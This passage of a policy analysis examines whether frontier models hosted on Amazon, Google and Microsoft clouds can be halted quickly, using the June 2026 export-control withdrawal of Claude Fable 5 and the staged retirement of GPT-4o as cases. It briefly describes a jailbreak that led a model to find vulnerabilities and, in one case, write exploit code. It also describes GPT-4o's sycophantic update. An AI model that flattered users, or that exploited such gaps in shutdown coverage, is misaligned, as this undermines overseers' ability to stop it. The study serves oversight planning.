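| Wherever there is capacity | Global endpoint | Global inference profile | Global Standard |
| Within one country or continent | Multi-region endpoint (US or EU) | Geographic inference profile | US Data Zone Standard |
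| One region only | Regional endpoint | In-Region endpoint, for some models | No equivalent for Claude |

An inference profile is Amazon's term for a model together with a list of regions that may handle the request.

If Google switched off Claude in one European region, only customers using that region's endpoint would get errors, because the EU and global endpoints would send requests elsewhere. To stop the model, Google would have to withdraw it from all three kinds of endpoint and then shut down the copies in every region.

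Google and Amazon both charge less for global routing. On Google's cloud, regional and multi-region endpoints cost 10% more than global ones for recent Claude models. Amazon discounts global routing by about 10% compared with geographic routing, according to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*. Customers with no legal reason to keep data in one place will usually pick the cheaper option, so a large share of requests may be able to move between regions.

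Google's customers have one strong commercial reason to stay on regional endpoints, which is that they can reserve a fixed amount of Claude capacity for a fixed price only there. These customers have paid for service they expect to have at busy times, and Google would have to break that promise to halt the model.

Amazon never changes the destination regions of a geographic profile after creating it, as AWS explains to customers in Switzerland and Austria, while its global profiles expand to include new regions as the company builds them. An inspector could therefore check a European profile against a fixed list, but would need Amazon's current records for a global profile, because a list even a few months old might be out of date.

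Investigators would have a similar problem. When Amazon retains prompts and answers from Fable 5, it stores them in the region that processed the request, so someone looking into misuse by a customer in Singapore might have to collect records from several continents.

### How many regions serve Claude

The regions that hold Claude's weights are hard to count because cloud companies usually list the regions from which customers can send requests, and these may not be the same. For example, Opus 5 has no single-region option at Bedrock's standard endpoint, so customers in every region reach it through geographic or global profiles.

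Sonnet 5 is a convenient model for a minimum count of regions because all three clouds offer it. Barking Iguana, a developer's blog, reports that on Bedrock it has geographic profiles for the US, Europe, Australia and India, a global profile, and single-region endpoints in three regions, including Singapore. If each geographic profile covers at least two regions, the four cover at least eight, and Singapore, which is outside all four areas, brings the minimum to nine.

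The areas vary by model. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* lists Japanese and Asia-Pacific profiles for some older Claude models, but Sonnet 5 has neither, so a customer in Tokyo has to use the global profile for it. An order to halt "Claude in Japan" would therefore mean different things for different models.

Claude runs in at least five Google Cloud regions. The US and EU endpoints each spread requests over two or more regions, and Anthropic's availability table also lists Asia-Pacific for Google. The table lists Canada for Amazon but not for Google. For Microsoft, it lists only the US, with Europe "coming soon", but the Q&A further down the same page describes European options on all three clouds. The table is more likely to be right, because the Azure-hosted version has only global and US settings. InfoQ found that a Claude deployment with a Swedish address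 could still send its requests to the US.

| Cloud | Areas where customers can keep Claude's processing | Regions that must serve Sonnet 5, at minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | US, Canada, Europe, Asia-Pacific | 9 |
| Google | US, Europe, Asia-Pacific | 5 |
| Microsoft Foundry | US | 1 |

The true numbers are probably much higher, at least for Amazon. AInauten, a news aggregator, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are available on Bedrock in more than 25 regions, though that count may again include regions that only forward requests.

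Adding regions doesn't change how many companies must act, but it makes a halt harder to check, because an auditor would have to confirm that the copies had stopped in each one.

### How much of Claude the clouds serve

Anthropic doesn't publish the share of Claude's work that goes through the clouds. Epoch AI estimates it from what Anthropic reportedly paid its partners in 2025, which was $360 million, or 8% of its $4.5 billion revenue.

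Anthropic reportedly gives its cloud partners about half of the gross margin on Claude sales through their platforms, meaning half of what is left after the cost of serving the model. Epoch AI assumes a margin between 40% and 80%, so the partners would get between 20% and 40% of the revenue. It concludes from the size of the payment that total sales through the clouds were roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of Claude's inference revenue.

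That conclusion fits only the upper part of the range. If partners got 40% of sales, the $360 million would imply sales of $900 million, or 20% of Anthropic's revenue. If they got 20%, sales would have been $1.8 billion, or 40% of revenue. Epoch AI's figure corresponds to a partner share of about 64 to 80%. A lower share would mean that the clouds handled considerably more of Claude's work than that figure implies.

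Inference took about 40% of Anthropic's computing budget, so 20 to 25% of inference is 8 to 10% of the total budget. Epoch AI rounds this to about 10%. With the low margin, the same calculation gives 16%. Ten percent of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 would be about 119,000 H100-equivalents.

The larger percentage is more useful for a halt because it leaves out research chips, which don't answer customers' requests. If Anthropic stopped everything it operated and its partners did nothing, roughly a fifth to a quarter of Claude's serving capacity would still be running, assuming that a dollar of sales takes about the same computing on every platform. The share could be very different for a particular model.

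Amazon and Google probably accounted for nearly all cloud sales in the year these figures cover, because Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft only in November 2025. Anthropic has since added versions that it operates itself on all three clouds. If customers move to them, Anthropic will be able to stop a larger share of Claude on its own, even if the clouds sell more of it.

### OpenAI's models on Azure and Bedrock

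OpenAI has less control over its models on Azure than Anthropic has over Claude there. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models as its own product within its own systems, whereas it only rents machines and a storefront to Anthropic for Claude. Microsoft must therefore hold working copies of OpenAI's weights, and its staff or software would have to shut the models down.

Epoch AI's high estimate is that the chips serving OpenAI's models at Microsoft equal about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, which would have been around 436,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's fleet was serving customers that year, so for every 50 chips OpenAI used for inference, Microsoft used up to 25, or a third of the combined total. A halt that covered only OpenAI's own service could have left up to a third of the inference chips running.

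Epoch AI also raises the possibility that developers "may lack operational control" over chips at their cloud partners, and so might be unable to move those chips from inference to research. This is a narrower problem than being unable to get a model stopped, but both arise because the cloud partners run the machines.

Anthropic counts all cloud sales of Claude as its own revenue, pays for the chips, including those in some machines it cannot log in to, and then pays the partner a share. OpenAI, by contrast, paid nothing for Microsoft's chips and received 20% of what Microsoft earned from hosting its models. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives any share of that revenue, according to Epoch AI.

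Microsoft kept running OpenAI's models on Azure after the renegotiation, so it evidently still has a license. The end of the revenue share doesn't settle whether OpenAI could require Microsoft to withdraw a model. If the license lets OpenAI recall a model for safety reasons, Microsoft would break the contract by refusing. Without such a clause, OpenAI could only ask, and Microsoft would weigh the request against revenue it no longer has to share. Because Microsoft is a separate company, a recall clause would mainly shorten the time it takes to agree, and suing an unwilling Microsoft would be far too slow for an emergency.

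OpenAI now sells through Amazon as well. AWS's *Introducing cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock* describes US and global profiles, and AWS's *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock* adds one that sends requests only between two regions in India. Amazon's rule that developers cannot enter the Bedrock accounts applies to OpenAI as it does to Anthropic. Amazon also does the monitoring, but it keeps only the traffic its software flags, for up to 30 days, rather than all traffic, as with Fable 5. OpenAI would need both Microsoft and Amazon to act to halt a model that it offers directly as well as on Azure and Bedrock.

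### Grok and Muse

Even developers with enormous data centers of their own sell through other companies' clouds. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 as ready for production use on the global and US endpoints from October 27, 2026. On November 9, Google added a preview of three of Meta's Muse models and released Claude Fable 5.2, all on the global endpoint.

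The notes list the endpoints for Grok and Muse but not who operates them, so Google may be running these models or passing requests to SpaceXAI and Meta. If Google runs them, SpaceXAI and Meta would each need Google's help to complete a halt. SpaceXAI could stop a training run at Colossus 2 without another company's help, but it might need that help to stop the finished model.

A government could restrict several developers' models at once with a single order to Google. The order could cut off Google's customers from Claude, Grok, Muse and Google's own Gemini, although the first three would remain available wherever else their developers sell them.

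## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. On Friday evening it withdrew both from all customers because the US government had put them under export controls that afternoon. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also selling Fable 5 by then, so Anthropic had to remove it from their platforms as well as its own.

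Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic built Fable 5 for general use and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for and block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a program that lets trusted organizations use its strongest models to find and fix software flaws. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that gets around its safeguards.

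### Amazon's report and the Friday calls

The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers were testing Fable 5 when they found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that he worried about the hacking abilities of all labs' frontier models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

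Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spoke with Anthropic for hours early in the day and could not get it to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Herrera and Nolan's source on the Anthropic side says the government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable's export as a security threat. In Herrera and Nolan's account, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or remove the models.

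Both accounts could be true if officials asked informally in the morning and raised national security only at 1 p.m. Either way, Anthropic had a chance to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and didn't take it. The deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., and the government's written demand arrived almost three hours later.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Kahn recalls in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that President Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, add that officials had approved a list of 111 organizations for Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had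 quickly cut off a global telecommunications company, apparently the same one, when the government asked. That request affected one customer and left every copy of the model running, which may be why it caused little trouble.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how much risk a single jailbreak demonstrated. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, and one told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen it find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every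 model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit.

These tests make a good case that this jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, though Anthropic ran them itself and had a lot of revenue at stake. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it and also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. But the tests can't rule out a worse jailbreak. Anthropic said in its statement that it expects someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Officials who take that prospect seriously will want to act before any harm appears, even if the developer sees only a minor bug and wants to keep its product on sale. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order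 if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

### A license requirement that became a shutdown

The written order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and addressed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reached the company at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is informed" letter, which under US export law lets the Commerce Department require one company to get a license for a particular product. The requirement applies at once, and the department doesn't have to write a general rule first. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

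Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a license before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). His stated reason was the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, Reuters (2026) reported from a copy of the letter. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies the main legal basis as a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

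The quoted sentence restricts who may receive the models, not whether Anthropic may run them, so in principle an American company could have gone on using Fable 5 with American staff. But under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving a controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Lutnick had also warned of criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

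The government therefore got a worldwide shutdown from a legal tool meant for restricting who can use a product, only because Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationalities. A developer that could do so could have obeyed the same letter while keeping every copy of the model running for Americans. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of people who use their AI tools. If developers and their customers build such controls, a second letter of this kind may interrupt much less of a model's use.

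The letter might also have failed in court. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog asks whether a provider exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and only the reply crosses the border. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Members of Congress also questioned the order in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary whose bureau administers export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

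These doubts did not slow the withdrawal, because Anthropic complied the same evening, though it said publicly that it disagreed. A developer that wanted to contest the order could have asked a judge to suspend it, and might have kept its model running until the judge decided.

### The evening of June 12

| Eastern time, June 12 | Event | Time from the written order |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes, by its side's account | 4 h 21 min before |
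| 5:21 p.m. | The written order arrives | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a status notice | 3 h 29 min after |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon posts a notice for Bedrock | 4 h 5 min after |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | About 4 h 40 min after |

Status pages usually give times in UTC, four hours ahead of Eastern time in June, so the original notices date some of these events June 13. The 8:50 p.m. time comes from a copy of Anthropic's notice in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). In a notice preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), Amazon wrote that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both models for all users in all regions. The incident page listed only Northern Virginia as affected, so a customer in Frankfurt or Tokyo who checked only their local region's status could easily have missed it.

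A notice's timestamp shows when it was posted, which may be before or after the model answered its last request. Anthropic announced in a headline at 8:50 p.m. that access was suspended, but Axios reports that users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic may have posted the notice as soon as it began cutting access and needed another hour to finish, or most users may have lost the model earlier and 10 p.m. is only an upper limit. Herrera and Nolan also report that both models were offline by 10 p.m., so the withdrawal took at most about four hours and forty minutes from the written order, and nine hours from the 1 p.m. call.

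Anthropic probably spent much of that time in discussion with officials. After they said they would impose export rules, Amodei and colleagues were still arguing that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. The engineering seems to have taken less time. If Anthropic asked Amazon to act at about the time it posted its own notice, Amazon agreed, arranged the withdrawal and told customers within 36 minutes. Anthropic may have asked earlier, but not before it had the order, so Amazon took about four hours at most.

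Because Amazon operates Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic had to persuade Amazon to act. This extra step seems to have delayed the halt by about half an hour, which is useful evidence of how much time a second operator adds.

Google also operates copies of Claude, but its part in the withdrawal is much harder to reconstruct. Google Cloud's release notes record the arrival of Fable 5 on June 9 and include product news from nine later days that month, but they don't mention the model's withdrawal. Google does use the same notes to announce when it discontinues other models. A post on Google Cloud's developer forum is good indirect evidence that Fable 5 was gone. When Claude Sonnet 5 launched at the end of June, Google Cloud wrote there that Fable 5 would "also be returning soon". The post doesn't give the time of the withdrawal, so the claim that every host stopped within hours rests partly on Anthropic's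 statement that it was removing access for all users.

Microsoft's launch post for Fable 5 on Foundry also has no notice that the model was suspended three days later. A monthly developer digest that Microsoft (2026) published on July 7 covers the general release of Claude on Foundry at length but does not mention the suspension. The missing notice matters less than at Google, because Anthropic operates Claude on Foundry and could stop it there by itself.

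GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, had begun offering Fable 5 in its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub's launch announcement doesn't mention the withdrawal either. But a GitHub post of July 1, reproduced by TraeAI (2026), describes the model as "now re-enabled", so Copilot users had evidently lost access to it before then.

### How the cut-off reached other products

Once the hosts cut access to Fable 5, requests from products built on it failed. Each company's staff then had to notice the failures, tell customers and choose another model, and some did this much faster than others.

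APIYI, a reseller of access to AI models, was among the quickest to respond. Its notice, *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026), went up at 10:25 p.m. Eastern time and says that Anthropic and AWS had paused the model at the source. Notion, which makes software for notes and office work, followed at 11:04 p.m. Its notice, reproduced in Pingoru's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026), says that custom agents set to use Fable 5 would use Opus 4.8 instead. Those agents could keep working overnight with a weaker model.

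Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that Netlify, which hosts websites and passes developers' requests on to AI companies, did not tell customers that requests to Fable 5 were failing until 4:25 a.m. on June 13. By then, eleven hours had passed since the order, and users had been without the model for more than six. Measuring the halt from the order to Netlify's notice would therefore make it seem more than twice as long as it was.

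GitLab, another code-hosting company, had the most visible trouble. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed on the model menu in the company's AI chat after Anthropic suspended it. Everyone who picked Fable 5 got an error, and the failed requests caused high error rates in GitLab's AI services until engineers released a fix that removed it from the menu. Customers could choose another model in the meantime. GitLab dates the incident June 13 but doesn't say when the errors began or ended.

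These delays inconvenienced customers but didn't keep Fable 5 running anywhere. If anything, GitLab's errors are evidence that the halt worked, because they came from requests that reached the old address and got no answer. Software that tries another host after a failure would not have restored access either, because no approved host was supposed to be offering the model.

The date a company closes its incident report is a poor guide to when a model came back. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on the morning of June 15, when Fable 5 was still unavailable everywhere. Notion kept its incident open until July 1.

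### Why the withdrawal was comparatively easy

Fable 5 had been out for only three days when it was withdrawn on a Friday night. Anthropic's statement calls it a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but having access to a model doesn't mean depending on it. GitHub was still introducing it gradually and had left it off by default for business customers, whose administrators had to switch it on and accept that Anthropic would keep their prompts for up to 30 days. Few companies could have tested the model, rebuilt an important system around it and removed the old one between Tuesday and Friday. A model that hospitals or banks had relied on for a year would be much harder to withdraw so suddenly.

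Customers could also switch to Opus 4.8, which was already running on the same platforms, under the same contracts and through much the same software. Anthropic, Amazon and APIYI all reminded customers that it was still available, and Notion's agents could switch to it within minutes. If the problem had affected the whole Claude family, for instance because an attack worked on every model in it, customers would have had no such fallback and many more would have objected.

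Most important, nobody who operated the model seems to have refused the order. Anthropic thought it was mistaken but obeyed it. Amazon had little reason to resist, since it had told the government about the jailbreak. Both companies are American and answer to the same authorities. If the cloud partners had refused, perhaps a fifth of Fable 5's capacity would have kept running, based on Epoch AI's estimate of their share of Claude in 2025.

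It is also easier to agree to a pause of unknown length than to delete a model, and every party could expect to get this one back. Anthropic lost sales while Fable 5 was down, but it kept the weights, and its statement on the night of the withdrawal promised to restore access as soon as possible.

### Whether anyone kept access

The notices cover only access to the models. Anthropic "suspended" it and Amazon agreed to "revoke" it, but neither company reported stopping the copies or clearing the weights from its servers. The public evidence therefore establishes only that requests stopped getting answers, which is less than a full halt.

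At least a few copies of Fable 5 probably kept running inside Anthropic, or started again soon after the withdrawal. During the suspension, the company compared Fable 5 with other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and trained a new classifier to protect it. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. All of this would be hard to do properly without a working copy of the model. The order allowed internal use as long as Anthropic kept its foreign employees away from the model. Since the government feared that foreign intelligence services would use Fable 5, a few copies in a closed test did no harm.

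The notices list no exceptions for anyone outside Anthropic. The company said it was removing access for all users, and Amazon's notice covered all users in all regions, so Glasswing partners should have lost Mythos 5 too. But a public status page would not mention an intelligence agency's own copy on a classified network, so the notices don't rule out that part of the government kept access.

The first known exception came two weeks later, on June 26, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026),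 in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

For the next few days, selected organizations could use the version with fewer safeguards, while the public could use neither version. That makes sense as a way to control who used the model, but not as a response to a fault in the model itself.

### How the models came back

Restoring the models took far longer than withdrawing them. Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but Herrera and Nolan report that talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no current model can have. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal to restore both models and develop a common way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is.

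Anthropic changed the protection around the model by training its new classifier to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which then go to Opus 4.8. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them, in a letter to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown.

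Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, July 1. Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes requests on to many models, restored it the same day. Nobody had to retrain the model, which Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, describes as the same one Vercel's customers had used between June 9 and June 12, with updated classifiers. GitHub also published its post about Copilot on July 1, and Notion closed its incident at 6:08 p.m. Eastern time.

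Access through the three big clouds returned on a separate schedule. On June 30 Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible", and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that it followed soon after July 1. Exact dates are hard to find. Google Cloud's public release notes, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), run to the middle of August but have no entry for Fable 5's withdrawal or return. An outside inspector could not have used them to find out when the model was running on Google's cloud.

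Some of what Anthropic agreed to during the suspension could shorten the argument before a future halt. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it does not promise to withdraw the model. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

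Mythos 5 returned more slowly than Fable 5. Anthropic said in its July 1 update that it had restored access to both models, but Info-Tech Research Group reported that Mythos 5 was still limited to the roughly 100 US organizations approved in June. Anthropic was still discussing access for its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, with the government, although the license requirement that had cut them off no longer applied.

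## Planned retirements and quick reversals: GPT-4o and other models

Few people depended on Fable 5 when Anthropic withdrew it, but developers also withdraw models that customers have used for years. They first deprecate a model, which means announcing that they will withdraw it, and then retire it. They usually leave weeks or months between the two steps, far longer than it takes to switch a model off, mostly to give customers time to move to another model.

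GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, has the longest public history of this kind. OpenAI rolled back a faulty update to it, removed the model without warning, restored it after protests and then retired it again in stages that run into 2027.

### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The update had reached everyone by April 25. On the night of April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to tone the behavior down, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI said the full rollback took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

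Few developers have published a figure like this for a model in heavy use. A halt would probably be quicker, because OpenAI had to load the old weights onto its servers while it kept ChatGPT running, and stopping a model doesn't require loading anything.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. According to KMJournal, it gave no advance notice, users protested, and the model was back within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the removal had been a mistake, and the company adopted a rule of announcing future removals in advance. The removal failed because many people wanted the old model back and OpenAI had no strong reason to refuse them, not because of any apparent technical problem. VentureBeat reports one critic's view that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of a problem, because the model catered to people's preferences so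 well that they resisted its retirement.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, and this time did not bring it back. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept it until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are chatbots that customers set up for a particular job. Old conversations moved to newer models. ChatGPT's voice and image features did not change, although both use base models similar to GPT-4o's. If OpenAI had been withdrawing GPT-4o because it was dangerous, someone would also have had to decide whether to stop those base models.

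### Where GPT-4o kept running

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API, a paid service that lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI told API customers that two dated versions of GPT-4o would shut down on January 14, 2027, eleven months after the model left ChatGPT.

Microsoft, which runs its own copies of OpenAI's models on Azure, set different dates. On March 31, 2026, it switched customers on its Standard service from the two oldest versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. Microsoft's June schedule still listed both versions, along with a third, and gave October 1 as their retirement date. The later date presumably applied to other kinds of deployment, such as reserved capacity. Under the same schedule, customers can run their own fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until October 2027.

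Core42, an Abu Dhabi company that sells access to many developers' models, lists GPT-4o until April 2027 in its *Model Deprecations and Retirements*. It retires models based on their availability from providers, so one of its suppliers, perhaps Microsoft, may have agreed to keep GPT-4o running well past October.

| Where customers could use GPT-4o | Last date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, most users | February 13, 2026 |
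| Azure Standard, two oldest versions | March 31, 2026 |
| ChatGPT, custom GPTs of business and education customers | April 3, 2026 |
| Azure, newest version | October 1, 2026 (scheduled) |
| OpenAI's API | January 14, 2027 (scheduled) |
| Core42 | April 14, 2027 (scheduled) |
| Azure, fine-tuned versions | October 1, 2027 (scheduled) |

The whole withdrawal is due to take almost 20 months. By February 2026, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from only one product, but people who read then that the company had retired the model could easily have concluded that it was gone.

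### How much warning customers get

Most large providers publish a standard notice period, and some reserve the right to move faster.

| Provider | Normal notice before retirement | Stated grounds for moving faster |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialized versions; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Safety or compliance concerns |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None stated |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months, or 45 days for some models launched since September 7, 2026 | None stated, except for one OpenAI model |
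| Microsoft Foundry | Date normally set at launch, 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Security or compliance problems |

The retirement of Claude Sonnet 4 is good evidence that these notice periods are a commercial choice. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic gave customers of its own service 62 days' notice that the model would retire on June 15. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* records that Amazon began its own notice period for Sonnet 4 on the same day but kept the model on Bedrock until October 14, 183 days later. Both companies were withdrawing the same model, so the difference can hardly be due to engineering. In June, Amazon removed Fable 5 from Bedrock within about four hours of the government's order.

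Companies that build Claude into their own products often give less warning. GitHub usually tells Copilot users about a month ahead, and it set May 6 for dropping Sonnet 4, well before Anthropic or Amazon retired it. The data company Snowflake planned to stop offering Claude Opus 4 on May 1, six weeks before Anthropic's own date, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. Dropping a model early does not necessarily stop any copies of it, because the company running the model can use the same servers for its other customers.

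Google's notice periods vary a lot. On July 8, 2026, Google Cloud announced that it would stop serving SpaceXAI's Grok 4.1 models on August 20, 43 days later. Microsoft's June schedule listed no retirement date for the Grok 4.1 models on Azure. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* shows that most older Claude models got six months' notice, but Claude 3 Opus got 32 days.

Providers don't always keep to their own minimum notice periods. OpenAI gave API users of GPT-4o 92 days' notice, about half the minimum in its policy for generally available models, and published no safety or compliance reason with the date. The shutdown drew a complaint on the OpenAI Developer Forum that it comes "without required notice". Amazon promises six months' notice for older models on Bedrock, but in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore it began the notice period for Claude 3 Haiku on October 10, 2026, and set the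 end date for November 13. Companies that cut notice short for ordinary business reasons could presumably do so in an emergency.

Companies also postpone or cancel planned retirements. Google had planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a model that makes and edits pictures, on October 2, 2026. Eighteen days before that date, it postponed the retirement to March 15, 2027. Google owns both the model and the cloud, so it didn't need another company's agreement to stop on time. GitHub had planned to retire Sonnet 4 on May 1, but that day it moved the date to May 6. Earlier in the year, GitHub had cancelled the retirement of a Google model and corrected its announcement two days after the planned date. An inspector checking which models are running would do better to send test requests than to trust the published schedules.

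### One model, several last days

Because each operator sets its own dates, one model can have very different last days on different clouds.

| Model | Anthropic's own service | Google Cloud | Amazon Bedrock | Azure | First to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 19, 2026 | May 11, 2026 | Apr 28 to Nov 13, 2026 | Not listed | 267 days |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Apr 20, 2026 | Aug 23, 2026 | Sep 10 to Nov 27, 2026 | Not listed | 221 days |
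| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2026 | No date listed | Jan 8, 2027 | Aug 5 or Oct 19, 2026 | 156 days |

Amazon withdrew two of these models from Bedrock region by region, so each has a range of dates. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* told customers to stop using Claude 3.7 Sonnet by April 28, but AWS's later list shows it available in Mumbai and London until November 13. Claude 3 Haiku was due to stay available longest in Canada.

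Anthropic's schedule, which Foundry follows, gives August 5 for Opus 4.1's retirement on Azure, while Microsoft's June schedule gave October 19. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because Anthropic announced the retirement only on June 5 and Microsoft may not have updated its list.

A cloud provider may stop serving a model before or after its developer does. Google shut down Claude 3 Opus on August 1, 2025, 157 days before Anthropic retired it from general availability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached its retirement date on Anthropic's service at the end of November 2026, but Amazon plans to keep it on Bedrock until April 8, 2027. Amazon lists 31 regions for the model, some of which may only forward requests. Retirement dates can be later still for government customers. Microsoft lists GPT-4.1 on Azure Government until October 14, 2027, a year after the date in its June schedule for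 commercial customers.

Customers can't move freely to whichever cloud retires a model last. Amazon closes a model to new customers once the notice period starts, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. Microsoft also closes deprecated models to new customers, and checks whether the Azure subscription has ever deployed that version. These rules reduce the number of people who depend on a model before it is retired. They would be useful in a slower safety withdrawal, where the danger is serious enough to stop new use but not to cut everyone off immediately.

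These gaps reflect separate business decisions, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if a developer told every host that a model was dangerous. A contract can also remove the gap. AWS's *Model lifecycle* exempts OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol from Amazon's usual rules. On Bedrock, that model follows OpenAI's retirement terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance. The two companies have therefore agreed on grounds for skipping the normal notice, which should save time in an emergency.

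### What keeps an old model running

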